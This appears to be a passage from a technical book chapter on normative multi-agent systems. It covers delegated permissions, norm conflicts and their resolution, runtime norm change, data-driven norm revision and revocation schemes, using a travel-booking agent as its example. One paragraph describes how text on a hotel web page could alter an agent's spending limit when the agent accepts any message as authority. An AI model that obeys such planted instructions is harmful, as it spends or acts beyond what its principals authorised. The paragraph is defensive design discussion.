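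The comparison is strict. Suppose a provider owes a partner 100 gigabytes of storage over ten days. Promising 50 gigabytes for the first five days and 50 for the last five does not satisfy the contract, because the partner is entitled to claim all 100 on the third day. Likewise, a hotel that owes a company 100 room-nights at any time in the year can't insist on 50 in each half of the year.

The contract covers a request if it comes from a member to whom the provider owes the resource, falls within the period and is for no more than the amount remaining. If the provider fails to grant such a request within a set time, it has violated its obligation, and nothing it does later removes the violation. If nobody makes a request, the provider still fulfils the obligation as long as its published policy met the contract throughout. The provider's duty is to respond to requests, just as the airline's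 duty to process a refund depends on the traveller asking for one.

An entitlement does not guarantee that the resource will be available. A provider can promise more than it has, which Sadighi Firozabadi and colleagues compare to airlines selling more tickets than there are seats. The contracts they describe can therefore include alternatives. For example, a provider may supply 50 gigabytes in each half of a period, or supply only 30 in the first half and make up for it with 90 in the second. An agent with an entitlement still needs a plan in case it is refused, but a refusal gives it grounds for a complaint and perhaps for compensation.

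In this framework, "entitlement" refers to the provider's published promise, and a provider that promises more than its contract requires can refuse the excess without violating the contract. The word is used even more loosely in commercial software. In a definition quoted by the access-control company Axiomatics, it is another name for a permission or access right, so an "entitlement" on a product's settings page may not oblige anyone to do anything.

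### Ability, permission and power

Only some people can change permissions and entitlements. If the employee writes to the agent, "Ignore the refund rule this time," the message may have no effect on the rule, but when the company's travel manager presses "approve" in the booking system, the agent gains a new permission. The manager has institutional power, which is the standing to change norms by an act that counts as changing them.

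Hohfeld included power in a second group of concepts, separate from rights and privileges. The logic of power relies on constitutive norms, which have the form "X counts as Y in context C". Broersen and colleagues credit a 1996 paper by Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot with starting the logical study of these norms. Jones and Sergot introduced a conditional, written ⇒ₛ, for the rules of an institution s. "A ⇒ₛ B" means that, in institution s, the act A is enough to create the state of affairs B. For the travel manager, A is pressing the button, B is the agent's permission to buy the ticket, and s is the company. Pressing the button changes nothing at the airline, which is a different institution with its own rules.

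Power is separate from both permission and the physical ability to act. In the following cases, a company's travel managers have the power to waive the refund rule but have orders not to waive it for their own trips.

| Case | Able to act? | Permitted? | Has power to waive the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A travel manager approves a colleague's non-refundable ticket | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A travel manager approves their own non-refundable ticket | Yes | No | Yes |
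| The employee tells the agent that the rule does not apply | Yes | Yes | No |
| A travel manager wants to approve a colleague's ticket but is locked out of the system | No | Yes | Yes |

Simple permission systems handle the second case badly. The approval is valid, so the agent may buy the ticket, but the manager has broken a rule by giving it. A system that doesn't represent power separately from permission would have to treat the approval as void or the manager as blameless. The third case is probably more common. The employee is free to send the message, and the agent learns something from it about what the employee wants, but the agent is still not permitted to buy the ticket.

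### A norm as a record

Vasconcelos and colleagues store each norm as a record with a fixed set of fields. The employee's instruction to send an itinerary by six o'clock would look like this:

| Field | What it holds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Obligation, permission or prohibition | Obligation |
| Bearer | The agent or agents the norm applies to | The booking agent |
| Role | The capacity in which the bearer acts | Travel booker |
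| Action | What the norm is about | Send an itinerary to the employee |
| Constraints | Limits on the values in the action | Total cost at most 500 euros |
| Introduced | When someone issued the norm | 9:00 |
| Active from | When it begins to apply | 9:00 |
| Expires | When it stops applying | 18:00 |
| Authority | To whom the bearer answers for complying | The employee |

Bearer and role can be left as variables, so that one record covers every agent in the company. An obligation's expiry time is its deadline. An obligation has been broken if it has expired and the log contains no action that satisfies it. A prohibition has been broken if the log contains an action that matches its bearer, role and action, has values that satisfy its constraints, and took place while the prohibition was active.

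The authority named in a norm's authority field is closely related to the norm's issuer, but the two can differ. For example, a travel office could issue a rule, while agents are accountable for following it to the employees they work for. A system that needs to identify who can withdraw a norm should therefore record the issuer separately.

Constraints also differ from conditions. "At most 500 euros" limits which itineraries are acceptable, whereas "if the flight is cancelled, rebook within an hour" creates an obligation only if an event occurs. Vasconcelos and colleagues only sketch how to add conditions, which require keeping the general rule separate from the obligations it produces in particular cases.

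Their records also concern actions rather than states of affairs. A ban on spending more than 400 euros is easy to check against a log of purchases, but a ban on the trip costing more than 400 euros is harder to check because a hotel can add a local tax at checkout, raising the total without any action by the agent. Sergot's operator E describes results without specifying how someone brings them about, so it suits the second kind of norm better, but a program using it needs a way to decide who caused the result.

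### What a delegated task requires

When the employee hands over the Vienna trip, the agent becomes obliged to book it. In standard deontic logic, this obligation implies permission to book it. Under the strict option of Vasconcelos and colleagues, it doesn't, because each action needs its own permission. An agent could then be obliged to book a room but have no permission to pay for it, so a delegator using such a system has to grant the matching permissions along with the task.

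It isn't always obvious which permissions a task requires, because a task has parts. Vasconcelos and colleagues have the designer list the parts in rules they call domain axioms. One rule might divide "book the trip" into reserving a flight, reserving a room, paying for both and giving the hotel the traveller's name. The system applies any norm on the whole task to each part, then checks the parts for conflicts. If the company forbids giving personal data to hotels outside the European Union, the agent can discover before it starts that its task includes something forbidden.

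Their main example is a rescue. A commander must evacuate aid workers from a dangerous area, while other norms forbid flying helicopters in bad weather and sharing drone intelligence with anyone. Evacuating people involves gathering intelligence, flying to the area and lifting them out, so when the weather turns bad, the obligation to evacuate clashes with the ban on flying, although neither norm mentions the other. The commander could ask a partner force, whose helicopters are unaffected by the weather, but it would need intelligence that the commander may not share. The system identifies both clashes and shows what exception each option would require, but it does not choose an option.

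Passing norms down in this way suits obligations better than prohibitions. Someone who must do a whole task must do each part of it. But if a company forbids its agents to book complete trips because it wants a person to put them together, the same procedure would also forbid the agents to reserve just a flight or just a room. A designer using domain axioms would have to treat prohibitions differently.

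A task may require entitlements and powers as well as permissions. An agent booking a hotel can't pay unless the bank honours the company card, which the company is entitled to expect under its contract with the bank. If the hotel asks the agent to accept cancellation terms, its acceptance will count only if it has the power to bind the company. A delegator who grants only the permission to "book a hotel" may have overlooked this entitlement and power.

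### Detecting a conflict

Suppose the employee has given the agent permission to book hotels costing up to 200 euros a night, and the company's travel office forbids hotels that are not on its approved list. Let C be the price of a room, and let L be 1 if the hotel is on the list and 0 if it is not. The two norms are:

- Permission: book(C, L), where C ≤ 200
- Prohibition: book(C, L), where L = 0

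In the method of Vasconcelos and colleagues, a prohibition conflicts with a permission or an obligation if three things are true:

1. The norms unify. This means that some way of filling in their variables makes the bearer, role and action of one identical to those of the other. Here both norms apply to the booking agent and both are about booking a hotel.
2. Some set of values satisfies the constraints of both norms. A room at 150 euros in an unlisted hotel does.
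3. The periods in which the norms are active overlap. Both are active this afternoon.

The norms therefore conflict, but only over unlisted hotels at 200 euros or less. The agent can avoid this conflict by booking a listed hotel, since it doesn't have to use a permission. A conflict between a prohibition and an obligation is worse. If the employee had ordered the agent to book a certain unlisted hotel, the agent would break a norm whatever it did.

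### Cutting back one of the norms

Vasconcelos and colleagues resolve a conflict between two norms by removing only the overlapping part of one, which they call curtailment, rather than cancelling the whole norm. The system negates the constraints of the norm it is keeping intact and adds them to the other norm.

If it keeps the prohibition, it adds "L is not 0" to the permission. The agent may then book listed hotels at up to 200 euros. If it keeps the permission, it adds "C is more than 200" to the prohibition, which then covers only unlisted hotels above that price. The results for four hotels are:

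| Hotel | Norms as written | Permission cut back | Prohibition cut back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed, 150 euros | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Unlisted, 150 euros | Permitted and forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Listed, 250 euros | No norm applies | No norm applies | No norm applies |
| Unlisted, 250 euros | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Either way, the method changes only the status of the second hotel. It doesn't settle whether the agent may book the third. The employee probably meant 200 euros as a limit, but the norm as written is a permission, not a prohibition on spending more. If weak permission is enough, the agent may book the 250-euro room.

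A norm with several constraints can split into pieces when it is cut back. In an example about placing a sensor on a grid, one norm requires a position with X between 10 and 50 and Y between 5 and 45, and another forbids positions with X between 5 and 60 and Y between 15 and 40. Cutting back the prohibition leaves two smaller ones, for X from 5 up to 10 and for X above 50 up to 60, both with Y still between 15 and 40. The system keeps both to preserve as much of the original prohibition as possible.

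This precision can require a lot of computation. A new norm that conflicts with n existing norms, each with c constraints, can split into as many as cⁿ pieces, which is 59,049 for ten norms of three constraints each. Vasconcelos and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice and suggest limiting the number of pieces or dividing the norms among separate activities.

Curtailment is also less precise about time than about values, because the curtailed norm keeps its original start and expiry times. If the travel office suspended unlisted hotels for one afternoon, the agent's week-long permission would be narrower for the whole week, unless someone undid the suspension's effects by removing it from the system.

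### Deciding which norm gives way

Lawyers have long used three rules to choose between conflicting norms: prefer the norm from the higher authority, the later norm, or the more specific one. Vasconcelos and colleagues express the first two as conditions that a program can test by comparing the authorities' ranks or when the norms were introduced. They name the third but do not formalise it.

In the hotel example, the rules give different results. Suppose the travel office issued its ban in January and the employee gave the permission this morning. The first rule favours the ban because the travel office ranks higher, while the second favours the permission because it is newer. The third gives no answer, because each norm covers cases that the other does not. The third rule would apply if the employee had given permission for one particular unlisted hotel near the meeting, because that permission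 would lie entirely within the ban and would look like an exception to it.

A designer who wants to use more than one rule therefore has to rank them. If the designer simply listed both in this system, the employee's new permission would override the travel office's ban despite the difference in rank. This is because, when someone adds a norm, the procedure cuts back an existing norm that conflicts with it if any rule requires this, and the "later norm prevails" rule always does. Rules can have conditions, however, so the designer could specify that the later norm prevails only between authorities of equal rank.

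If no rule applies, the system cuts back the new norm. This protects established norms, but a delegator's change of mind then has no effect wherever it conflicts with an earlier instruction, unless the designer has provided for it. An earlier version of the method always cut back the prohibition to keep agents' choices open. That may suit a group of equals, but in a company it would let any employee's permission override any ban.

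### Conflicts caused by passing on a task

An agent with no conflicts among its own norms can create a conflict by delegating. Suppose the booking agent passes the hotel reservation to an outside program, and the company forbids outside programs to handle travellers' passport details. The booking agent could have made the reservation without breaking any norm. The outside program is now obliged to make the reservation and, if the hotel asks for a passport number, also prohibited from making it.

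Vasconcelos and colleagues detect such cases with delegation axioms, which state who can pass which norms to whom, and for which actions. When a norm on a task can pass to another agent, the system works out what that agent's norms would be and checks them for conflicts in the usual way. An agent can pass norms only along a fixed ordering of roles, such as from commander to lieutenant to sergeant. The check does not detect loops, in which a task comes back to an agent that has already passed it on, so a designer would have to add a test for them.

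The axioms also determine whom the receiving agent answers to, which affects later conflicts. In a military example, a lieutenant who must carry out reconnaissance for a commander passes the intelligence gathering to a sergeant, who then answers to the commander. The sergeant passes the interviews to a soldier, who answers to the sergeant. If a lieutenant has forbidden soldiers to interview civilians, the "higher authority" rule would let the order to interview override the ban if the soldier answered to the commander for it, but not if the soldier answered to the sergeant. Delegating a task can therefore lower its priority, even though the commander still wants it done.

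### Decisions left to the designer

The method finds conflicts only among norms and actions that someone has described. If nobody has recorded that reserving a room involves giving a passport number, the conflict goes unnoticed until the hotel asks for the number. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that preparing such descriptions for realistic settings takes careful work with people who know the domain. The designer also has to choose the default for actions that no norm mentions and the order of the precedence rules. These choices can matter more than any individual norm. In the hotel example, they determine whether the agent may book the unlisted room at 150 euros and whether it may book the listed one at 250.

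Even a set of norms without conflicts doesn't determine whether an agent will comply. *Normative KGP Agents*, by Sadri, Stathis and Toni, gives the example of an agent, John, who has 600 pounds, wants a computer that costs 500 and has just received a parking fine of 150. No two norms conflict, but John can't afford both the computer and the fine. In their design, the programmer sets priorities between an agent's own goals and the goals that norms give it, and these priorities can change with circumstances. Under one setting of the priorities, John pays the fine and looks for a cheaper way to upgrade his old computer, while under another he buys the new one and ignores the fine.

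## Changing the norms while the system runs

A company that cuts its travel budget while its agents are booking trips has to decide whether the cut applies to those trips. Changing the general rule is quick, but that rule has already been used to set a limit for each open trip, and the agents may have spent some of the money. The person making the cut also needs the authority to make it. If an agent has passed part of its task to another program, that program's permissions may have to change too.

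### Rules and the cases they create

A norm scheme is a general rule, and a norm instance is the particular obligation or prohibition that the rule creates for one case. Dell’Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, write a prohibition as (φC, φP, φD), where φC is the condition that brings it into force, φP is the state it forbids, and φD is the deadline at which it ends. In their example, a vehicle that enters the second kilometre of a highway must not drive faster than 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh. The scheme covers the whole road all day, while each vehicle that enters the second kilometre gets its own instance, which ends at the seventh.

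A travel budget can have the same form:

- φC: an employee has handed over trip t.
- φP: the total cost of trip t is more than 500 euros.
- φD: the agent has sent the itinerary for trip t.

If the agent is working on 200 trips, there is one scheme and there are 200 instances.

Nick Tinnemeier, Mehdi Dastani and John-Jules Meyer built a programming language for norm change around this distinction in 2010. The language has obligations and prohibitions but no operator for permission. To let an agent do more, a programmer therefore has to remove or weaken a prohibition, which gives the agent only a weak permission.

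### Three ways to make a change

Let S be the set of schemes and I the set of instances now in force. A change rule has a condition β, such as "the finance office has announced a cut". When β is true, the rule turns the current pair ⟨S, I⟩ into a new one. It can do so in three ways:

- **Change one instance.** ⟨S, I⟩ → ⟨S, (I \ {i}) ∪ {i′}⟩. The system takes out instance i and puts i′ in its place. The scheme stays the same, so new cases still get the old limit.
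- **Change the scheme and preserve its instances.** ⟨S, I⟩ → ⟨(S \ {s}) ∪ {s′}, I⟩. The system replaces scheme s with s′, and the cases already open keep the limits they started with.
- **Change the scheme and revise its instances.** ⟨S, I⟩ → ⟨(S \ {s}) ∪ {s′}, (I \ Iₛ) ∪ Iₛ′⟩. Here Iₛ contains the open instances that s produced, and Iₛ′ contains the instances that s′ would have produced for the same cases.

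A rule can also delete a norm without replacing it, by leaving out i′ or s′. A scheme change is retroactive if it revises instances and non-retroactive if it preserves them.

### A cut in the middle of a booking

Suppose the employee asks the agent to book a second trip, to Prague, while the limit is 500 euros. The agent pays 270 euros for a refundable flight and is about to pay 150 for a room, which would bring the total to 420. Before it does, the finance office lowers the limit to 300.

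| Type of change | Limit for the Prague trip | May the agent pay for the room? | Limit for the next trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this instance | 300 euros | No, because 30 euros are left | 500 euros |
| Scheme, preserving instances | 500 euros | Yes | 300 euros |
| Scheme, revising instances | 300 euros | No, because 30 euros are left | 300 euros |

Preserving the instance is right when people have already acted on the old limit and starting again would be very disruptive. The employee may have arranged two meetings around that flight, and a cheaper one might arrive too late for both. Preserving the instance also makes agents easier to rely on, because a hotel or colleague dealing with one can assume it will finish what it began.

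Revising the instance is right when the reason for the change also applies to unfinished work. If the company has run short of cash, preserving 200 open instances could let its agents spend up to 40,000 euros more than the new limit allows. The case for revising is even clearer when a hotel is banned because guests have fallen ill, since an agent should not complete a booking there just because it started before the ban.

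A company can also combine the two by adding a condition to the rule. For example, it could revise the limit only for trips on which the agent has not yet paid for anything. The Prague trip would keep its 500-euro limit, and the company would still get most of the savings if few agents were partway through a booking.

### How far back a change reaches

Now suppose the agent had paid for both the flight and the room before the cut. The total is 420 euros, and the revised instance forbids a total above 300. The agent is in violation as soon as the limit changes, even if it does nothing more, because the norm forbids a state of affairs. A ban on making payments that take the total above 300 would not have this effect, as long as the system compares each payment with the limit in force when the agent made it.

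Lawyers make a related distinction between abrogating a norm and annulling it. Abrogation ends the norm from now on but can leave its past effects in place. Annulment treats the norm as though it had never been valid, so it can remove those effects too. If the company annulled its old budget, it could call the Prague booking unauthorised even though the agent had followed every rule in force that afternoon. Revising an instance changes a limit that arose in the past, but it can leave the judgement of past payments unchanged.

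A system that punishes violations should therefore record when each version of a norm applied. Without those times, an administrator who looks at the Prague trip a month later will find a limit of 300, a cost of 420 and no sign that the agent complied.

### Undoing a change

The finance office might find another source of money an hour later and restore the old limit. Ideally, this would return everything to its previous state. In theories of belief change, a property called recovery requires that someone who gives up a belief and then accepts it again regains all their original beliefs. For norms, recovery would mean that removing a norm and adding it again restores the original norms.

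Changes to instances can break this property. Suppose a scheme obliges the agent to send an itinerary by six whenever an employee hands over a trip. An employee hands over a trip at nine in the morning. At three in the afternoon, an administrator deletes the scheme and its open instances by mistake, and restores the scheme at four. The restored scheme creates no obligation for this trip because the handover does not happen again. The agent no longer has to send the itinerary, although the list of general rules is the same as before.

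Exceptions can disappear in the same way. Suppose the travel manager had raised the limit for one trip to 600 euros. A cut that revises every instance sets that limit to 300, and the reversal sets it to 500 along with the rest. To restore the 600-euro limit, the system must have kept a copy of the old instances or a log of every change.

The order of changes can also matter. If one rule sets every limit to 300 euros and another raises limits by 20% during a trade fair, a limit of 500 euros becomes 360 when the first rule is applied first, but 300 when it is applied second. The new norms may also contradict norms that nobody changed, so the system has to check for conflicts again, for example with the method of Vasconcelos and colleagues. Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer leave open what order the rules should apply in and whether the resulting norms are consistent.

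### Who may change the norms

A change rule is only as safe as its condition, β. If β is "a message announces a new limit", anyone who can send the agent a message can change its budget, including a hotel whose web page contains the words "your limit is now 900 euros". If β is "the finance office has announced a new limit", the condition specifies who has institutional power over the limit, and the system has to verify who sent the message.

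The system can make some changes automatically, under rules that people set in advance. For example, a rule can suspend the 300-euro limit whenever an airport closes and stranded travellers need rooms immediately.

A third possibility is a layered protocol in which the agents themselves can propose changes. The bottom layer contains the norms of the task, such as how much each agent may spend from a shared travel fund. The layer above sets out who may propose a change to those norms, who decides on it and when it takes effect. For example, a booking agent might propose a higher hotel limit for the week of a trade fair, and the other agents that draw on the fund might vote on it. A further layer can govern changes to the voting procedure, such as replacing a simple majority with a decision by the travel manager. The agents can keep booking under the old norms until a vote is complete.

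The top layer needs to stay fixed while the system runs, or agents could vote away every restriction on them. Even with a fixed top layer, a series of small changes can move the norms far from what the company intended. Five successive increases of 20% raise a 500-euro limit to more than 1,240 euros. A designer can prevent this by comparing each proposal with a fixed reference version and rejecting any that differs too much from it. Comparing each proposal only with the current norms would let all five increases through.

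### Learning from data which norm to change

All these rules depend on somebody knowing which change would help. Dell'Anna (2021) argues in *Data-Driven Supervision of Autonomous Systems* that designers often cannot know this in advance. On a road shared by self-driving cars from many owners, for example, designers don't control how the cars work, and the city's objectives may change. Dell'Anna therefore proposes a supervisor program that watches the system and revises norms that aren't achieving the objectives. The supervisor has to choose the direction of each revision, such as making a norm stricter or more relaxed, and its size, since a large change can make the system less stable.

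Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, in *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, built such a supervisor for simulated city traffic. It monitors three things: the context, whether cars and junctions obey each norm, and whether the city achieves its objectives. The contexts were day or night, in normal or extreme weather. The objectives were that cars should take on average less than 2.5 times the ideal travel time and that there should be fewer than four accidents a day. The supervisor puts these observations into a Bayesian network, a model that estimates how probable one event is given others. Once further observations hardly change the estimates, it checks whether the objectives are likely enough to be met. If they aren't, it picks the context with the worst results and decides what to do with each norm there:

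| What the data show | Suggested revision |
|---|---|
| The city does better with the norm switched off | Disable or relax it |
| The city does better when cars violate the norm than when they obey it | Relax it |
| The city does better when cars obey the norm, and violations best explain the failure | Strengthen it or replace it with a different one |
| The city does better when cars obey the norm, and they are already obeying it | Leave it or strengthen it |

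The second row lets the system learn from disobedience. If traffic flows better when drivers ignore a rule, the rule may be forbidding something useful. But the correlations the network finds can mislead. If drivers speed mostly when the road is clear, speeding will coincide with short journeys even if it does little to shorten them. Separating the data by context helps only if the designer has included the relevant context.

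The simulation used a map of the German city of Eichstätt with 450 streets and 1,200 intersections. One car in ten was self-driving. The norms could oblige these cars to follow an adaptive or a fixed navigation service, and oblige junctions to use adaptive traffic lights, fixed lights or priority signs. These options combined into 12 sets of norms. Choosing one set for each of four contexts gave 20,736 possible configurations, of which Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz tested 84. They compared two versions of their method with three searches that did not use the data on how well each norm worked.

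The benefit depended on how good the result had to be. When 15 of the 84 configurations were acceptable, the informed searches needed an average of 1.9 revisions and the others 15.5, or 87.7% fewer for the informed searches. With eight acceptable configurations, the averages were 8.5 and 22.4, or 61.9% fewer. When only the two best were acceptable, the informed searches needed 72.3 revisions and the others 77.1. These two differed a lot from the rest, so small improvements to an ordinary configuration rarely led to them. The supervisor can choose only among norms that people have supplied, and in this city even the two best configurations had only about a 54% average probability of achieving the objectives.

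### Changing the penalty instead of the rule

A system can also keep a norm and change the penalty for breaking it. Dell’Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, treat a norm as a pair (p, s), where p is the required state and s is the sanction for violating it. They assume the supervisor knows how much each type of driver would pay to go fast, and how common each type is. The supervisor can then estimate the largest share of drivers who would break a speed limit at each fine.

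The probability of achieving the objectives O depends on how often drivers obey:

P(O) = P(O | obeyed) × P(obeyed) + P(O | violated) × P(violated)

Suppose the road achieves its objectives 90% of the time when drivers obey the limit and 40% of the time when they break it. If half of them break it, P(O) is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65. The city's target is 0.8. P(O) rises by 0.05 for every 10 points the violation rate falls, so the rate has to fall by 30 points, from 50% to 20%. The supervisor then looks for the fine that comes closest to this rate. If a fine of 2 would leave up to 25% of drivers speeding and a fine of 3 would leave none, it chooses 2. If 25% do speed, P(O) is 0.775, which is still too low, so the supervisor has to revise the norms again.

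Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz call this the sensitivity strategy. Their simpler synergy strategy determines only whether violations should rise or fall, then tries the nearest new fine in that direction. They tested both on a simulated two-lane ring road with 40 or 100 cars, with or without an obstacle. Four possible fines in each of these four contexts gave 256 configurations.

The synergy and sensitivity strategies took an average of 9.85 steps to find an acceptable configuration, compared with 92.39 for three uninformed searches. The second average exaggerates the advantage because one uninformed search took 209 steps. The best uninformed search took 31.5, compared with 14.7 for synergy and 5.0 for sensitivity. Synergy was slower than the best uninformed search in two of the six scenarios, while sensitivity was faster than all three in every scenario. Sensitivity's advantage over synergy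 suggests that it helps to estimate the size of a change as well as its direction.

In one scenario, most drivers were cautious and the speed limit was very low. With few cars and an obstacle on the road, between 9% and 17% of drivers broke the limit in the acceptable configurations. A fine high enough to stop all speeding would have made the results worse. A person seeing this might conclude that the limit was wrong and raise it, but this supervisor could change only the fine.

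More norms make the search harder. In his thesis, Dell'Anna adds a second norm to the speed limit, a minimum distance between cars. With four possible fines for each norm, there are 16 combinations per context, or 65,536 configurations for four contexts. He used two contexts to keep the experiments manageable, which brought the number back to 256. The Bayesian network has a similar problem, because its tables grow exponentially with the number of norms.

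### Revising rules from recorded journeys

The 2022 method of Dell'Anna and colleagues starts from a set of recorded journeys that a person or another program has labelled good or bad for the system's objectives. It doesn't need information about what drivers want. A perfect norm would forbid every bad journey and allow every good one. Deciding whether such a norm exists is NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. The method therefore searches for a norm that wrongly forbids or allows fewer journeys than the current one.

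The method can revise a prohibition by changing its condition, forbidden state or deadline. For instance, it can weaken the limit of 70 km/h between the second and seventh kilometres by narrowing the condition (only trucks), narrowing the forbidden state (only speeds above 90) or making the deadline earlier (the fifth kilometre). The opposite changes strengthen the limit. An alteration can combine weakening and strengthening, for example by applying the limit only to trucks but keeping it in force until the ninth kilometre.

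In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Abstract)*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues report 100 highway simulations, each with a randomly generated norm and 1,500 vehicles. A quarter of the vehicles ignored the norm. A journey counted as good if the vehicle kept its emissions below a threshold and covered the ten kilometres in less than 450 seconds. The original norms classified an average of 54% of journeys correctly. Weakening the norms raised this to 56%, strengthening them to 75% and altering them to 78%. In a wider set of experiments, the average improvement was about 30% on the journeys used to revise the norms and about 13% on journeys the method had not seen.

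The gap between 30% and 13% suggests that part of the improvement comes from fitting peculiarities of the recorded journeys. Random norms are also easy to improve on, and an experienced engineer's rule might leave less room for improvement. More importantly, accuracy measures how well a norm sorts journeys that drivers made under the old norm. Drivers will behave differently under the new one. Some may slow down where the limit applies and speed up afterwards, which could raise emissions again. To find out, a supervisor has to enforce the new norm and collect new data. Dell'Anna and colleagues plan to do this by combining the method with their earlier supervisor.

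A company could use such methods on its travel rules if its agents made thousands of bookings a year, but one employee's six trips a year would provide too little data. The company could label each trip by its final cost and by whether the traveller arrived on time, and learn whether the ban on non-refundable tickets saves money. It would also need some variety in what its agents did. If the booking system blocks every non-refundable ticket, there will be no data on what happens when an agent buys one, and the company can only compare periods with and without the rule.

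These methods also give little guidance on cases already under way. When the supervisor lowers a speed limit, a car between the second and seventh kilometres already has an instance of the old limit. Dell'Anna and colleagues leave the effect of a revision on the existing body of norms to future work, so a designer who adopts their supervisor must still decide whether to preserve or revise existing instances.

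### Revoking a permission that an agent has passed on

Revocation means withdrawing a permission that someone granted earlier. It becomes complicated when the holder has passed the permission on. Suppose the travel office lets the booking agent use the company card and share that right, and the booking agent gives access to a program that specialises in hotels:

travel office → booking agent → hotel program

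If the travel office now revokes the booking agent's access, the hotel program may have to lose its access too. Cramer and Casini point out in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* that this depends on the reason for the revocation. If an employee moves to another job in the company, the permissions they granted to colleagues should usually stand, because they were properly given. If the employee abused their rights, the people they let in are suspect as well. Likewise, the hotel program can keep its access if the company is merely replacing the booking agent with a newer version, but should lose it if someone has taken control of the booking agent.

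In *Revocations*, Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001) classified the ways to revoke a permission along three dimensions, based on how existing database systems worked. In the table, the finance office has separately given the booking agent access to the card.

| Dimension | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation: what happens further down the chain? | Local: the hotel program keeps its access | Global: the hotel program loses its access |
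| Dominance: what happens to grants from others? | Weak: the finance office's grant to the booking agent stands | Strong: the travel office can override that grant if the finance office's authority depends on it |
| Resilience: what happens if someone grants access again? | Delete: the new grant works | Negative: a recorded ban blocks the new grant until someone lifts the ban |

Two options in each of three dimensions give eight schemes. A global revocation is often called cascading because it passes down the chain. In a local revocation, removing the link to the booking agent would leave the hotel program's access without a basis, so the system creates a direct grant from the travel office to the hotel program. The travel office is then responsible for the access of a program it may never have heard of, which is a good reason to list such grants for a person to review.

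Cramer and Casini found that some of these schemes give undesirable results. In one of their cases, the travel office has granted access directly to both the booking agent and the hotel program. The booking agent is about to send the hotel program a second grant, and the travel office is about to send a strong, global deletion of the booking agent's access. If the deletion arrives first, the hotel program keeps its access. If the second grant arrives first, it leaves the hotel program worse off, because the deletion then removes all the program's access, including what the travel office granted directly.

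In another case, the travel office lets a security program revoke other programs' access, and the security program deletes the booking agent's access. Later the travel office finds the security program unreliable and takes away its right to revoke. The booking agent still has no access, because the deletion removed the original grant. Cramer and Casini would have the security program record a ban instead and leave the grant in place. The ban applies only while the security program has the authority to issue it, so the booking agent's access returns when the travel office withdraws that authority, without anyone having to remember the original grant.

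They also drop the combination of weak and resilient as contradictory, because a weak revocation leaves other people's grants alone, while a resilient one blocks grants that others make later. They then divide dominance into three levels. The new middle level lets a revocation override only grantors whose authority depends on the revoker, and the strongest level lets it override all grantors. This leaves ten possible kinds of revocation.

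To test whether a set of definitions makes sense, Cramer and Casini state four requirements:

- A local revocation changes nobody's access except its target's.
- Making a revocation resilient has no immediate effect on who has access, and matters only when someone makes a later grant.
- No revocation gives anyone more access, unless it removes somebody's right to carry out strong revocations.
- The order of two actions matters only where the type of revocation implies that it should.

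Hagström and colleagues had defined two versions of their system. The one that gives precedence to grants meets three of these four requirements, and the one that gives precedence to bans meets two. Both fail the last requirement, as the case of the extra grant shows. Cramer and Casini define a system that meets all four.

Aucher, Barker and colleagues, in *Dynamics in Delegation and Revocation Schemes*, express a family of revocation schemes in a logic that also represents trust, which is often the reason for choosing a cascading revocation. *Revocation in the privilege calculus* applies the classification to certificates, which can either give an agent a permission or give it the authority to create permissions for others. In the hotel example, this separation could allow the travel office to let the booking agent keep using the card but no longer share it. The classification's resilience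 dimension does not apply in the privilege calculus.

Checking who has access can also be hard. Cramer, Van Hertum and Lapauw (2016), in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, proved that this problem is NP-complete for one resilient revocation scheme. A chain of three agents is easy to check by hand, but the result matters for organisations where many agents grant and revoke permissions among themselves and a program has to work out whether a request is allowed before responding.

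Revoking an agent's permissions leaves its obligations in place. If the hotel program has agreed to reserve a room by five o'clock and loses access to the card at four, it is still obliged to reserve the room but has no permitted way to do so. The travel office should therefore revise or cancel that obligation when it revokes the access, and tell the booking agent that nobody is now reserving the room. If the hotel program has already paid, revoking its access does not return the money, and someone with the authority to cancel the booking has to cancel it separately.

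## Systems that set an agent's autonomy through policies

A policy is a norm written so that a machine can check and enforce it. The company's rule against non-refundable tickets becomes a policy once the booking software can test each purchase against it and refuse those that break it. Administrators can change what an agent may do without rewriting the agent, and the limit applies even to agents that other companies built. Researchers developed policy systems in the early 2000s for uses including military coalitions and spaceflight. By 2026, programming agents on ordinary laptops were checking commands against policies.

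### What an agent can do and what it may do

Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy*, distinguish self-sufficiency from freedom to decide, much as Falcone and Castelfranchi do, but call that freedom, which policies limit, self-directedness. They express both as sets of actions that a program can reason about:

| Set | What it contains | In the Vienna trip |
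|---|---|---|
| Potential actions | Every action the system has a term for | Booking flights, trains and rooms |
| Possible actions | Potential actions that someone could plausibly carry out now | Booking a flight that still has seats |
| Permitted actions | Actions that policies allow | Buying any refundable ticket within the budget |
| Available actions | Actions that are both possible and permitted | Buying a refundable ticket on a flight with seats |
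| Independently achievable actions | Available actions that the agent can complete alone | Reserving a room through a hotel's website |
| Jointly achievable actions | Available actions that need more than one party | Reserving a room by telephone, with the travel desk making the call |
| Obligated actions | Actions that policies require | Sending the itinerary by six |

A problem arises when an agent is obligated to perform an action it cannot achieve, as when it must reserve a room and every approved hotel is full. Meeting obligations also takes time and money, so each new one can make others harder to meet.

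Jung and colleagues want to permit only the actions that the agent can probably carry out. They compare giving an unsophisticated agent unlimited freedom to leaving a child alone in city streets at rush hour, but they also think too many constraints waste a capable agent. They therefore aim to balance convenience, which favours delegating everything, against comfort, which favours keeping back whatever the agent can't be trusted to do well.

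### How KAoS applies a policy

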